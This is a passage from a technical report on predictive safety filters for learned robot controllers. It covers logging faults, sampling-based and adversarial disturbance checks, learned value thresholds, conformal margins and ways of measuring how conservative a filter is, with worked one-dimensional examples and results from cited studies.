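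The proof covers the algorithm, but software can depart from the algorithm. To find such faults, engineers need a log of the measured state, the value V, the index k, the source of each input, and the arrival time of each result.

| Fault | Consequence | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stale plan index | The filter applies an input planned for another step | k doesn't rise by one after a refusal or return to 1 after a pass |
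| Solver timeout | The filter refuses actions that may be safe | Refusals have no value V, and k climbs to T far from any constraint |
| Late approval | The filter applies an action checked for an old state | The input takes effect more than one cycle after the measurement |
| Chattering | The input jumps back and forth | k repeatedly returns to 1 after a few steps |

If the filter does not update the index k, the guarantee can fail in one step. In the worked example, if k stayed at 0 after the first action, the filter would repeat u = 0 at x = 0.7 instead of braking. The states reveal this fault even without a record of k, because the deviation leaves the tube although each single-step prediction error lies within D. If the single-step errors also lie outside D, the disturbance bound is wrong.

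Engineers should also log "no solution" separately from a timeout or a positive V. The cone programme always has a solution when the planned inputs respect their limits, so this message points to a faulty plan or a numerical problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's basic requirements. A switching filter can use its stored plan as that fallback, but only if the software rejects the learned action when the solver returns an error.

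Chattering can occur even when the code is correct. Suppose the task policy in the one-dimensional example always proposes +0.1, there is no disturbance, and the filter uses the 14-step check. From x = 0.4, the action passes and moves the state to 0.58. The filter then rejects the next four proposals while the stored plan brings the state back to 0.41, where the action passes again. This cycle repeats every five to seven steps, and the input jumps from +0.1 to −0.18 each time.

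Rapid switching strains the actuators and can also undermine the safety guarantee. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) points out that the bounds on model error may not hold for rapid input changes that engineers didn't include when they identified the model. If so, logged prediction errors would peak just after each switch.

That paper reduces chattering with a longer prediction horizon. Another remedy is to return control to the task policy only when V falls below a negative threshold, or only after several consecutive checks have passed. Both rules preserve the guarantee because they only make the filter refuse more often, and the stored plan or the terminal controller covers every refusal. However, they delay the task policy's return to control.

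## Checks that test fewer disturbances

Covering every disturbance in D takes a lot of computation and depends on bounds that are hard to get. For a pendulum, the cone programme of Li and colleagues took almost three control steps to solve, and Fang and Chou left the linearisation error out of the tube for their 61-state robot. Other filters simulate the full nonlinear model, with the fallback network reacting at every step, but only under some of the disturbances in D. Simulation requires no bound on curvature or enclosure of the network's outputs, but it proves nothing about the disturbances that the filter didn't simulate.

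### Keeping the worst of N simulations

Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, build a control barrier function at runtime from sampled disturbances. In each control cycle, their filter

1. draws N disturbance sequences from D;
2. simulates the fallback policy from the current state under each sequence;
3. finds the largest constraint value h along each simulated path;
4. takes the largest of these N numbers as the value V of the state;
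5. computes how V changes with the state, and applies the input closest to the task policy's proposal that keeps V from rising too fast.

In the third step, the true maximum usually falls between two of the fixed times at which the simulation records the state. Using the highest recorded value instead barely affects V but can badly distort its slope, which the last step needs. For example, if a mass moves towards a wall at speed v and brakes at 1 m/s², it stops after v seconds, and each extra 1 m/s of speed moves the stopping point by about v metres. The slope computed from the recorded points is the time of the highest one, which stays constant as v changes and then jumps by a whole time step. The filter therefore fits a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the recorded values of h and uses the curve's maximum. This removes the error completely for the braking mass.

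The choice of samples matters because, when the disturbance enters the model linearly, its worst value often lies at a corner of the disturbance set D. Knoedler and colleagues therefore draw some samples uniformly from D and others only from its corners.

In the one-dimensional example, the corners are +0.1 and −0.1. Suppose the fallback brakes fully, and the filter draws 64 sequences by picking a corner at random at each step.

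| Starting state | Upward pushes in a row that break the constraint | Chance that the 64 samples reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | over 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.76 | 18 | 0.02% |

All three states lie outside the maximal safe set, but the check reliably rejects only the first. Later cycles draw new samples and will probably detect the danger once x has risen to 0.9, when no controller can guarantee a return. The check is much weaker without the corners. If the filter draws each disturbance uniformly between −0.1 and +0.1, fewer than one sequence in 2,000 starting from 0.9 violates the constraint, so 64 samples include a violation at most about 3% of the time.

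A designer who expects a constant push can add the constant sequences to the sample, which makes the check exact in this example. With more state variables, the worst sequence may switch between corners partway through, and there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences over 50 steps even with only two corners.

Knoedler and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the sampled sequences within the simulated horizon. The filter also has no terminal set, so the horizon must be long enough to include the most dangerous moment. In a simulation without disturbances, a Segway violated its constraints with a five-second horizon but not with a ten-second one. Extending the horizon to thirty seconds did not visibly change the safe region.

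The filter was tested on a small quadcopter that flew random trajectories past a circular obstacle. The quadcopter was modeled as a point mass, and modeling errors were counted as a disturbance on its acceleration. With 64 samples and a five-second horizon, the filter ran 100 times per second on a laptop. It kept the quadcopter clear of the obstacle on all six trajectories, while a version that assumed an exact model collided on all six. That version could also avoid collisions, but only with a more cautious limit on how fast V may rise, and a designer would not know that limit in advance. The two versions clearly differ, although six successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

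Sampling disturbances helped less on a simulated off-road car. The crash rate was 0.80 with no filter, 0.12 with a barrier that ignored disturbances, and 0.09 with one that sampled them, so most of the improvement came from having a filter.

### Sampling from a known distribution

A filter can turn sampling into a probability bound if it knows how likely each disturbance is. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, assume that the disturbances are independent draws from a known distribution. Their filter simulates the proposed action and then the fallback policy K times, with new random disturbances each time. The action passes only if all K paths reach the terminal set safely. The number of simulations is

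K = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), rounded up.

Here ε is the acceptable chance that the fallback fails to return, and δ is the acceptable chance that the check gets this wrong. If the true chance of failure is above ε, each simulation succeeds with a probability below 1 − ε, so all K succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)^K, which is at most δ. With both set to 5%, K is 59. (The paper gives both as 0.95 in its experiments, but its 59 samples correspond to 0.05.)

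A check that tests fewer disturbances can certify states that a worst-case check must reject. In the one-dimensional example with independent uniform noise, the chance of a violation from x = 0.9 is below one in 2,000, so the probability that all 59 simulations succeed is at least 97%. Accepting the state is reasonable if the noise behaves this way. But a constant push of +0.1, which is within the permitted range, violates the constraint in three steps. The guarantee would fail in that case because the disturbances are not independent.

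Bastani and colleagues note that their method can also handle disturbances that are correlated in time, provided the filter samples whole sequences from the correct distribution. To handle slopes this way, the designer would need to know how often they occur and how long they last.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that worst-case checks are not inherently more cautious than probabilistic ones. In their view, a filter that guards against irrelevant events has too broad a design domain, and the designer should narrow it. They point out that nobody certifies a lift for 95% of the loads up to its limit. The argument works well for single events such as a heavy load, but less well for unlikely combinations of ordinary events. A bound on each step's disturbance cannot exclude a long run of maximum pushes without also excluding a single maximum push. The designer would have to bound whole sequences,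 for example by limiting the sum of the disturbances in each one.

Bastani and colleagues' filter can guarantee safety over an entire run only if it shrinks ε and δ at every step, so that the risks add up to a fixed total. With totals of 5%, the first check needs 114 simulations and the hundredth needs about 4.2 million. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, 59 simulations took 0.39 seconds, so 4.2 million would take more than seven hours. Bastani and colleagues expect practical versions to keep ε and δ constant, which gives a guarantee for each step but not for the whole run.

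Even so, their method is much faster than an earlier one that estimated the reachable states from samples and then checked them. With ε and δ at 5%, the earlier method needed 57 seconds per step. Its sample count is proportional to the state dimension divided by ε², whereas the newer method's count grows roughly as 1/ε and doesn't depend on the dimension.

The filter prevented every violation in 100 random runs on the cart and 100 on a simulated bicycle model of a car, even after the researchers added noise or enlarged the obstacles. But it stopped the vehicle permanently in about half of the original bicycle runs, probably because an obstacle blocked the way. The added noise was Gaussian and therefore unbounded, while the proof assumes bounded disturbances. In tests on a simulated four-legged "ant", the researchers estimated the terminal set by sampling instead of proving it.

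*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a filter that requires less knowledge of the disturbance. The filter uses only the disturbance's quantiles, which are the levels the disturbance stays below with given probabilities. It can also estimate the distribution from data.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses a model without disturbances and samples control sequences instead. The filter passes an action if at least one sampled sequence would keep the system safe afterwards. Its probability bound concerns unnecessary overrides and does not cover wind or model error. When the filter rejects an action, it is unlikely that more than a fraction ε of the sequences it could have drawn were safe.

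### One match against a learned adversary

The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues simulates only one path. After the proposed action, the learned fallback controls the simulated robot while a network trained to make the fallback fail supplies the disturbances. The action passes if the simulated robot reaches the terminal set within the horizon without falling.

Checking one path would be enough if the adversary always found the worst disturbance sequence. Once the proposed action and the fallback are fixed, each disturbance sequence leads to one path with one reach-avoid value. The worst sequence produces the highest value, so if that value is zero or below, all the others are too. The filter would then cover every disturbance in D without the conservatism of a tube.

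In the one-dimensional example, the worst adversary always pushes away from zero with the full 0.1. Simulating full braking against it certifies every state below 0.75, given a long enough horizon. But if training produced an adversary that pushes with only 0.08, the filter would certify states up to 0.85. Nguyen and colleagues have no proof that training finds the worst adversary. The adversary must also be the worst for this particular fallback from every state, so one that is strong on average may still miss an attack that works from only a few states.

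The errors are therefore the reverse of those in a tube check. When a tube check passes an action, the pass is a proof, but a refusal may be unnecessary. When the gameplay filter predicts a fall, it has found a disturbance in D that defeats the fallback after the proposed action, assuming the simulator is accurate. When it predicts a safe return, a stronger disturbance may still cause a fall. (If the simulated robot neither falls nor reaches the terminal set in time, the filter also refuses the action, without having proved anything.)

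Testing fewer disturbances makes it practical to check larger systems. Each check used an off-the-shelf physics simulator for four-legged robots, with 36 state variables and 12 inputs, to simulate three seconds of motion in 300 steps on one core of a laptop processor. The robot requested a check about 3.5 times per second over a wireless link, and the result determined which policy ran for the next ten control steps.

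The filter was designed for pulls of up to 50 newtons and compared with a value-threshold filter, which intervenes when a learned safety value crosses a fixed limit.

| Filter | Tugging runs without a fall | Rough-terrain runs without a fall | Override rate, tugging | Override rate, terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 17% | 19% |
| Value threshold | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10% | 22% |
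| None | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | – | – |

Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the hardware results as a precise comparison, because they could not reproduce identical conditions. For example, people pulled the rope by hand, so the forces varied. The difference between 7 and 4 could easily be chance, while the difference between 10 and 5 is harder to explain that way. The strength of the pulls also supports the gameplay filter. All three of the robot's falls with that filter came in runs where a pull exceeded the 50-newton bound, whereas with the threshold filter it also fell in a run where the strongest pull was 40 newtons. But in the successful terrain runs, the robot took 41 seconds on average to reach the goal with the gameplay filter, 34 with the threshold filter and 16 with no filter.

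A simulated stress test shows how much a learned adversary can miss. The researchers trained a new adversary to defeat the finished gameplay filter, then simulated 1,000 games for each pairing. The robot stayed up in 3% of games against this adversary, 84% under random disturbances from D, and 89% under random extreme points of D. Some of the falls may have been unavoidable, since nobody knows this robot's maximal safe set. But the gap between 3% and 89% shows that random disturbances, even extreme ones, are a poor test of the worst case.

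With the value-threshold filter, the robot stayed up in 86% of games under both kinds of random disturbance. It stayed up in 44% of games against the adversary trained to defeat that filter, but in only 10% against the adversary trained to defeat the gameplay filter. So an adversary trained against one filter can still fail to find a much stronger attack on it.

Requiring the path to end in the terminal set made the filter more reliable. In a separate simulation, the gameplay filter prevented every fall even with a horizon of ten steps, though it intervened more often than with a longer one. Without the terminal condition, short horizons led to more falls than using no filter. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method shouldn't be solely responsible for a system where failure would be catastrophic.

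### Reading safety from a learned value

A value-threshold filter evaluates a trained network at the proposed action, without simulating a path, and intervenes if the value is above −m, where m is a safety margin. This takes very little computation, but the filter inherits every error of the network. For example, ISAACS's learned value rated some unsafe states as safe. A larger margin removes some of these errors but makes the filter reject more safe actions. Nguyen and colleagues chose their threshold by trying a range of values, which gives no guarantee for states they didn't test.

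They found the learned value often unreliable or too cautious, and argue that a simulated match is better because most of its uncertainty comes from the adversary. The simulation runs the same fallback network as the robot, so it predicts the fallback exactly, and the physics simulator is fairly reliable. A learned value combines errors from the fallback, the physics and the adversary into one number, so nobody can separate them.

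In April 2026, Oh and colleagues used the value in a gentler way, as a control barrier function. Let V(x) be the worst future constraint value under the best controller, and let Q(x, u, d) be the value after input u and disturbance d. In the simplest case, the filter picks the input closest to the proposal that satisfies

max_d Q(x, u, d) ≤ c V(x), with c between 0 and 1.

V is negative inside the safe set, so the filter must preserve at least a fraction c of the current safety margin in each step. Some input always does this, because the best input keeps the worst Q equal to V(x), and V(x) ≤ cV(x) when V(x) is zero or below. The next state is then also safe, so the same argument applies there. Oh and colleagues use this argument to prove that the exact value function is a valid barrier function on the whole maximal safe set.

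At x = 0.5 in the one-dimensional example, V is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With c = 0.9, the next state may be at most 0.55, so the barrier filter accepts only inputs up to −0.15. The ideal switching filter and the barrier filter with c = 0.5 both accept inputs up to +0.05. As with the car's barrier filter, requiring too large a margin makes the filter reject safe actions.

The theorem requires the exact value function. In practice, the filter uses a learned Q and takes the worst disturbance d from a learned network instead of searching for it, so its guarantee covers only disturbance networks similar to that one. Oh and colleagues tested this approach on a pendulum against a worst-case disturbance computed on a grid for each filter. All 20 trajectories that started near the edge of the learned safe set stayed safe.

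Another simulation applied forces of up to 50 newtons to a 36-state four-legged robot. The robot avoided falling in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38% with a filter that switches to the fallback at the last moment, and in 16% with the unfiltered policy. The switching filter kept jumping between the task policy and the fallback, and the robot often made little progress. The barrier filter changed the task policy's control inputs much less.

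These results overstate how robust the barrier filter is, because the disturbance in every trial came from the same network that the filter uses to predict the worst case. The stress test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that an adversary trained against the finished filter could do far more damage.

### Setting the margin with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Seo and Bajcsy used to set their disturbance limits, can also set the margin from data instead of by hand. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, apply it to a simulated car overtaking another on a highway. They picked one state at random from each of 10,000 runs. From each state they ran the learned fallback to find the value it achieves, and recorded how over-optimistic the learned value was. The margin m is a high quantile of these errors.

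For example, with 99 recorded errors and an acceptable failure chance of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If a new error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 5%. This holds for any network and any shape of the distribution.

It does need the calibration data and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. As with Seo and Bajcsy's limits, the filter can break this condition, because changing the margin changes which states the car visits. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

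The bound applies to one state at a time and averages over all states and calibration sets, so the errors may concentrate in the most dangerous situations. With a 6% chance of failure per step, it gives no useful guarantee for a run of 200 steps. The highway model has no disturbance term, so the bound covers network errors but not wind or changes in friction. Engineers could include disturbances in the calibration runs, but the bound would then hold only if those disturbances occurred as often in operation as in the data.

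Tabbara and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, and calibrated each for a 6% chance of failure. In 50 test runs per network, the car violated its constraints in 2% to 22% of runs, against 46% without a filter. The network with the largest margin had the most violations. Its large margin made the filter switch to the fallback early, in states that were rare in the fallback's training, and there the fallback sometimes steered badly. A larger margin therefore helps only if the fallback still works in the states where the filter switches to it. Choosing between the five networks' fallbacks at each step lowered the violation rate to 4%, close to the best single network's 2%.

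To get a bound for whole runs, they test the finished filter from new random starting states. If k of N runs fail, they give the probability that another run is safe as at least

(N − k) / (N + 1).

The two failures in 50 runs of the combined filter would give 48/51, or 94%. This test avoids the change in the source because it uses the filter in its final form. But the derivation sets the confidence level after counting the failures, while conformal prediction requires setting it beforehand. A lucky set of test runs can therefore give a figure above the true success rate. A standard confidence interval avoids this problem and puts the success rate at 88% or more with 95% confidence. Both figures apply only to starting states and conditions like those in the test.

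The table compares what each method covers and the largest system on which the researchers ran it.

| Method | Disturbances covered | Guarantee | Online cost | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of N simulations (Knoedler and colleagues) | The N sampled sequences | Safety for those sequences within the horizon | 64 simulations, 100 times per second on a laptop | Simulated F-16 with 16 states, for computing time only |
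| Statistical shielding (Bastani and colleagues) | Sequences from a known distribution | A chosen probability of safe return, per step | 59 simulations, 0.39 s for a cart and pole | Simulated four-legged "ant" |
| Gameplay filter (Nguyen and colleagues) | One sequence from a learned adversary | None, unless the adversary is the worst | One three-second simulation, about 3.5 times per second | Real four-legged robots with 36 states |
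| Plain value threshold (Nguyen and colleagues) | Those the network learned to handle | None | One network evaluation | Real four-legged robot with 36 states |
| Learned barrier function (Oh and colleagues) | The predicted worst disturbance | Holds for similar disturbance networks, if the learned value is exact | Two network evaluations per candidate input | Simulated four-legged robot with 36 states |
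| Conformal threshold (Tabbara and colleagues) | Those in the calibration data, none in the highway test | A probability averaged over states like those in the data | One network evaluation | Simulated highway with 10 states |

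## Measuring how much of the safe set a check gives away

A filter refuses any action it fails to prove safe, so anyone judging a finished filter has to work out which of the refused actions were dangerous and which were safe.

The check refuses safe actions for two reasons. Sometimes the fallback would recover against every disturbance in D, but the tube around its path is too wide for the check to confirm it. In other cases the fallback would fail where a better controller would succeed, and a test that only runs the fallback cannot detect these cases.

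### Four measures

The certified share is the volume of the certified set divided by the volume of the maximal safe set. In the one-dimensional example, the five-step check with feedback has a certified share of 73%. For an unsound check, only the part of the certified set inside the maximal safe set should count. Otherwise the disturbance-free check would score 133%. Volume also weights all states equally, including many the machine never visits, so it helps to weight states by how often the task policy reaches them.

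The safe rate is the share of runs without a violation under the worst-case disturbance, starting from states inside the maximal safe set. It is a poor measure of conservatism. In the pendulum test of Oh and colleagues, two hand-designed barrier functions had much smaller safe sets than the learned one, yet each of the three filters kept all 20 of its runs safe. The runs also didn't reveal that one of the hand-designed functions isn't a valid barrier function once the motor's torque limit applies.

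The override rate depends on the task policy as well as the filter, because a policy that proposes more unsafe actions needs more overrides. The fair baseline is therefore the override rate of the ideal filter supervising the same policy. Kim and colleagues compare filters by their "filter-inactive set", the states in which a filter leaves the policy's action alone. Neither measure captures how much a filter changes an action, so Oh and colleagues also record the squared difference between the proposed and applied inputs.

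The last measure is the loss of task performance. Here too the baseline should be the ideal filter, since an unfiltered policy may earn part of its reward by taking risks.

These measures can disagree sharply. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a planner steering a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. Filters check each action and brake the ball if they reject it. Three of them work from camera images and the ball's own motion, each using a different latent state (a network's compressed version of its observations). The fourth, a reference filter, reads the block's position directly from the simulator. The researchers calibrated all four to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

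| Filter's input | Safe actions refused | Episodes with an override | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% |
| True state, including the block | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| The planner's latent state | 30% | 79% | 39% |
| Latent state trained for planning and safety | 32% | 81% | 32% |
| Latent state trained only for safety | 19% | 57% | 72% |

The filter that used the true state and the one that used the planner's latent state refused similar shares of safe actions, but the planner reached almost twice as many goals with the true-state filter. The refusal rates were measured on random actions, whereas the number of goals reached depends on whether the filter refuses the particular actions the planner needs. Overrides were also a poor guide to the number of goals reached, since the last filter intervened in more than half of the episodes without reducing it.

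Comparisons of conservatism also have to use the same safety level for every filter. When Mootz and colleagues let the three latent filters pass 20% of dangerous actions, all three refused only about 4% of safe ones, and the differences between them disappeared. "Safe" here means that braking would have prevented contact, so the figures leave out actions that only a better fallback could have made safe.

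### Small systems: comparing with the exact answer

For a model with few state variables, a Hamilton-Jacobi solver can compute the maximal safe set on a grid. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Give the solver and the filter the same model, time step, constraints, input limits and D.
2. Run the solver's backward recursion until the values stop changing.
3. Run the filter's check at every grid point, using the fallback's own action as the proposal. To measure refused actions as well as refused states, repeat this with a range of other proposals.
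4. Count the safe points that the filter refuses and the unsafe points that it certifies.

If a supposedly sound check certifies unsafe points, either the proof has a gap or the grid is too coarse near the edge of the set. Refining the grid usually shows which is the cause, because numerical errors shrink with the grid spacing.

A single score for both kinds of error can mislead. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compare networks that approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value for two aircraft on a possible collision course. Three relative coordinates describe the encounter, so they can solve it on a grid with 81 points per axis. They also trained networks on the same encounter in absolute coordinates, which require six state variables, and checked them against the three-variable solution converted to those coordinates. This gives a reference answer for a larger system with little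 computation.

DeepReach, the standard network, classified 1.2% of the unsafe six-variable states as safe and 0.3% of the safe ones as unsafe. For ConDR, whose training pushes errors towards caution, the rates were 0.06% and 0.65%. A common score for such comparisons divides the overlap of the true and predicted unsafe sets by their union. DeepReach scored higher, 0.950 against 0.924, although it misclassified twenty times as many unsafe states as safe.

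Givens and colleagues therefore also shifted each network's threshold until it missed at most 1% of unsafe states, and compared how much of the state space each network then rejected. In the three-variable version, ConDR rejected 8.82% and DeepReach 9.00%, while the true unsafe set takes up 8.63%. In the six-variable version, ConDR rejected 7.63% and DeepReach 7.60%, so ConDR had no advantage over moving DeepReach's threshold.

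ConDR did better in simulated flights. Starting from states the grid had confirmed as safe, it had no collisions in the three-variable version against an opponent that always turned towards it. The other networks matched this only with higher thresholds, and then intervened 60% to 80% more often. All these comparisons cover a fixed horizon of one time unit, so they don't measure how much of the indefinitely safe set each network finds.

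### Larger systems: working from both sides

On larger systems, a tester can train an adversary against the finished filter to search for disturbances that cause failures after the filter has passed an action. If the disturbance lies in D and the simulator is accurate, a single failure disproves the filter's guarantee. The stress test by Nguyen and colleagues showed that random disturbances are a poor substitute for a trained adversary.

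The tester also runs the fallback from states that the filter refused, against the same kind of adversary. If the fallback keeps the system safe, the refusal was probably unnecessary. The share of refused states where this happens is an estimate of the filter's conservatism.

This estimate can be too large or too small. In the one-dimensional example, the maximal safe set extends to 0.75 on each side, and an exact five-step check with full braking certifies states up to 0.549, leaving a gap of 0.201 on each side. Against an adversary that pushes with only 0.08, the fallback would survive from every state up to 0.85, making the estimated gap 0.301, about 50% too large. If the fallback brakes with only 0.20, the five-step check certifies states up to 0.40, and the fallback survives from states up to 0.50 against the true worst case. The estimated gap is then 0.10, but the real gap is 0.35 because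 a better fallback could recover from states up to 0.75.

Such runs can't prove that a state is safe or unsafe, so strict bounds on the gap take more work. To prove that a refused state was safe, engineers can run a slower and tighter check offline, with a longer horizon or a jointly optimised trajectory. To prove that a state is unsafe, they can fix one disturbance sequence and show that no input sequence keeps the system safe under it. No real policy can then guarantee safety, because even inputs chosen with the whole disturbance sequence known in advance would fail. In the one-dimensional example, applying this method with a constant disturbance of +0.1 shows that every state above 0.75 is unsafe.

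For a linear system with convex constraints, a solver can reliably establish that no such input sequence exists. For a nonlinear system, the solver may fail to find a sequence that does exist. The method also misses some unsafe states, because from them a controller that knew the disturbances in advance could stay safe under any single disturbance sequence. The states that neither proof covers show how much about the filter remains unknown.

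Without either proof, we can only compare filters with each other. Givens and colleagues tested a group of three vehicles with nine state variables and a quadrotor with thirteen, both without disturbances. The vehicles collided in 4.2% of runs with ConDR and 12.6% with DeepReach. The quadrotor collided in 5.2% and 8.1%, respectively. ConDR is the better filter in these tests, but nobody knows how many of the remaining collisions were avoidable.

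They also sampled 200,000 points to measure how far each network departs from the Hamilton-Jacobi conditions, then enlarged its unsafe set to compensate. For the nine-variable system, ConDR's enlarged set took up 25% of the state space and DeepReach's 38%. ConDR therefore appears less conservative, but the sampled bound covers only 99% of points, so neither enlarged set is guaranteed to contain every unsafe state.

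### How ISAACS compared with simpler filters

The ISAACS experiment comes closest to a full evaluation of the procedure described in this report. Hsu and colleagues compared filters on the simulated car with five state variables, which could still be solved on a grid. They took the disturbance from that solution, with a bound of 0.1 on each state variable's rate of change.

The test uses 395 starting states from which the trained fallback survives this disturbance but the task policy breaks a constraint. A filter could therefore have avoided every failure by using the fallback from the start. The test excludes the roughly one in ten safe states from which the fallback itself fails, so it measures the filters rather than the fallback.

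With a horizon of 50 steps, or five seconds, the full check against every disturbance kept all runs safe. A filter that simulated a single path against an adversarial disturbance kept 99% safe (about 4 failures in 395 runs), and one that used the sign of the learned value kept 94% safe (about 24 failures). Adding a margin of 0.05 to the learned value raised the latter to 100%, but finding that margin took trial and error, which is hard to do before a real machine is in use.

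This test uses the disturbance that is worst against the best possible controller. A disturbance fitted to each filter, as in the pendulum test of Oh and colleagues, could do more damage and might have lowered the safe rates of the two simpler car filters. It wouldn't affect the full check as long as the check's allowance for linearisation error is large enough.

The drawback was more frequent overrides. The ISAACS paper describes the added conservatism as "moderate". A year later, many of the same researchers called it "significant" in a paper arguing for the gameplay filter, a method that avoids it. They wrote that ISAACS overrode the task policy five times as often as the least restrictive filter.

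The factor of five is more informative than either adjective, but its practical effect depends on how often the ideal filter intervenes. An increase from 1% of steps to 5% may hardly matter, while an increase from 15% to 75% would leave the task policy in control only a quarter of the time. The factor could also be quite different for other starting states. In every one of these runs, the task policy was heading for a violation, so even the ideal filter had to intervene, which it would rarely need to do on routine drives.

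The single-path filter used the same learned fallback as the full check and came close to the ideal filter's override rate, so a weak fallback can't explain most of the full check's extra overrides. Because the full check adds the tube, the likely causes are the tracking gains, the growth of the sets over 50 steps and the allowance for linearisation error. A small part of the extra caution was necessary, since the single-path filter let some runs fail.

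### Finding the cause of unnecessary refusals

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to any predictive filter by collecting refused states from the log, changing one part of the check offline, and counting how many refusals disappear. Some of these changes make the check unsound and are suitable only for diagnosis.

| Cause | Offline test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| D is too large | Shrink D and compare its limits with logged prediction errors | Improve the model, or let the bound vary with speed, input or conditions |
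| Weak fallback | Let a slow optimiser choose the trajectory, then run the same check | Retrain from the refused states, or try several fallbacks |
| No feedback or poor gains | Optimise the gains for the same trajectory | Use optimised gains and leave input free for corrections |
| Loose set representation | Recompute the tube with exact polytopes or more generators | Use zonotopes and simplify them less often |
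| Loose linearisation bounds | Set the error term to zero | Bound curvature locally and rescale the units |
| Short horizon | Double the horizon | Use a faster solver, or start from a larger terminal set |
| Small terminal set | Substitute a larger set that a slow offline method has verified | Use a gentler terminal controller, or add states with proven returns |

The reach-avoid value helps to decide where to start looking for the cause. If the terminal term makes the value positive, the horizon or the terminal set is a likely cause. If a constraint halfway along the path makes it positive, the tube may be too wide or the fallback may pass too close to an obstacle. If the planned inputs leave no room for corrections, the plan is too aggressive.

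Changing one part of a check at a time can miss a cause of its loss. In the one-dimensional example, neither feedback nor a twenty-step horizon alone improves the two-step check with fixed inputs, but together they raise its limit from 0.403 to 0.737. Two changes can also remove much of the same loss. The five-step check with feedback certifies up to 0.549. Doubling its terminal set raises the limit to 0.65, and doubling its horizon raises it to 0.67. Doing both raises it to 0.71, a gain of 0.16, while the separate gains add up to 0.22. It therefore helps to test promising changes in pairs as well as one at a time.

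Checks also often become loose when they bound related effects separately. Oh and colleagues note that many robust barrier functions subtract one term large enough to cover the disturbance's worst effect. If that term is larger than necessary, the safe set shrinks. A check that finds the worst disturbance for the actual state and input can avoid this loss, but it needs more computation or a more detailed model.

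Shrinking D takes the most care because extra caution may protect against errors that nobody has measured. Givens and colleagues trained ConDR with several safety margins, then made the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed level until the speed error was about as large as the margin, and then rose. The predicted unsafe set also matched the true one less closely, roughly in proportion to the margin. A designer who removes a margin to reduce overrides also gives up this protection.

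The input to a camera-based filter can also look the same in a safe and a dangerous situation, and the filter then has to refuse both or accept both. A better tube won't fix this. Mootz and colleagues measure the problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and calculating the overlap, which is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of the safe examples to accept none of the dangerous ones.

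The overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent state and 44% to 46% for the latent state trained only for safety. An experiment to find out why used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter with the planner's latent state couldn't distinguish the scenes in any pair. The block was visible in the images, but the network had discarded it. With the latent state trained only for safety, the filter made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of pairs.

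The overlap is only a rough guide. Doubling the number of latent cells lowered it to 84–86% and 37%, and a trained classifier can separate examples within a cell. Missing information also doesn't explain every refusal. With the same type of classifier, the filter refused 26% of safe actions when it had the true state but only 16% when it had the latent state trained for safety. The true state includes the block's position, so the small classifier must have used it less effectively.

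### What a smaller certified set does to a learning policy

A filter that runs during training also limits what the task policy can learn. Suppose a policy in the one-dimensional example earns the most reward by aiming for x = 0.6 at every step. The ideal filter allows this because it accepts predicted next states up to 0.65, and so does the twenty-step check with feedback, which accepts them up to 0.634. The five-step check accepts them only up to 0.41, so the policy never gets data from the region where the reward is highest, however long it trains.

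Even inside the certified set, a filter can replace many unsafe actions with the same safe one. They then all get the same return, so the returns don't indicate which was closer to being acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. If the learning algorithm computes gradients through the filter, they can vanish. A switching filter makes aliasing worse because it replaces every action it refuses in a given cycle with the same stored input. At x = 0.5 in the example, the ideal filter refuses 40% of the input range and the five-step check refuses 88%.

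*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce performance, although researchers have often concluded from such effects that safety filters must. The best policy trained and run behind a perfect filter earns the same reward as the best policy that never breaks a constraint. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so each safe policy earns the same reward with it as without it. It also turns any other policy into a safe one, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy.

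The theorem requires bounded rewards, dynamics that don't change over time, and a start inside the maximal safe set. The same filter must run in training and in use, and its output must depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A filter with a stored plan doesn't meet this last condition, because the action it substitutes depends on which step of the plan comes next. Including the plan in the state would fix this in principle, but the policy would then have to learn from a much larger state.

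A perfect filter is the harder condition to meet and is unattainable for most robots, but the argument also covers some imperfect filters. A sound filter doesn't reduce the final reward if it accepts every action of at least one optimal safe policy, as the twenty-step check does for the target of 0.6. The certified share alone therefore can't determine how much reward is lost. A filter may exclude a large part of the safe set that isn't needed for the task, or a small part that contains the goal.

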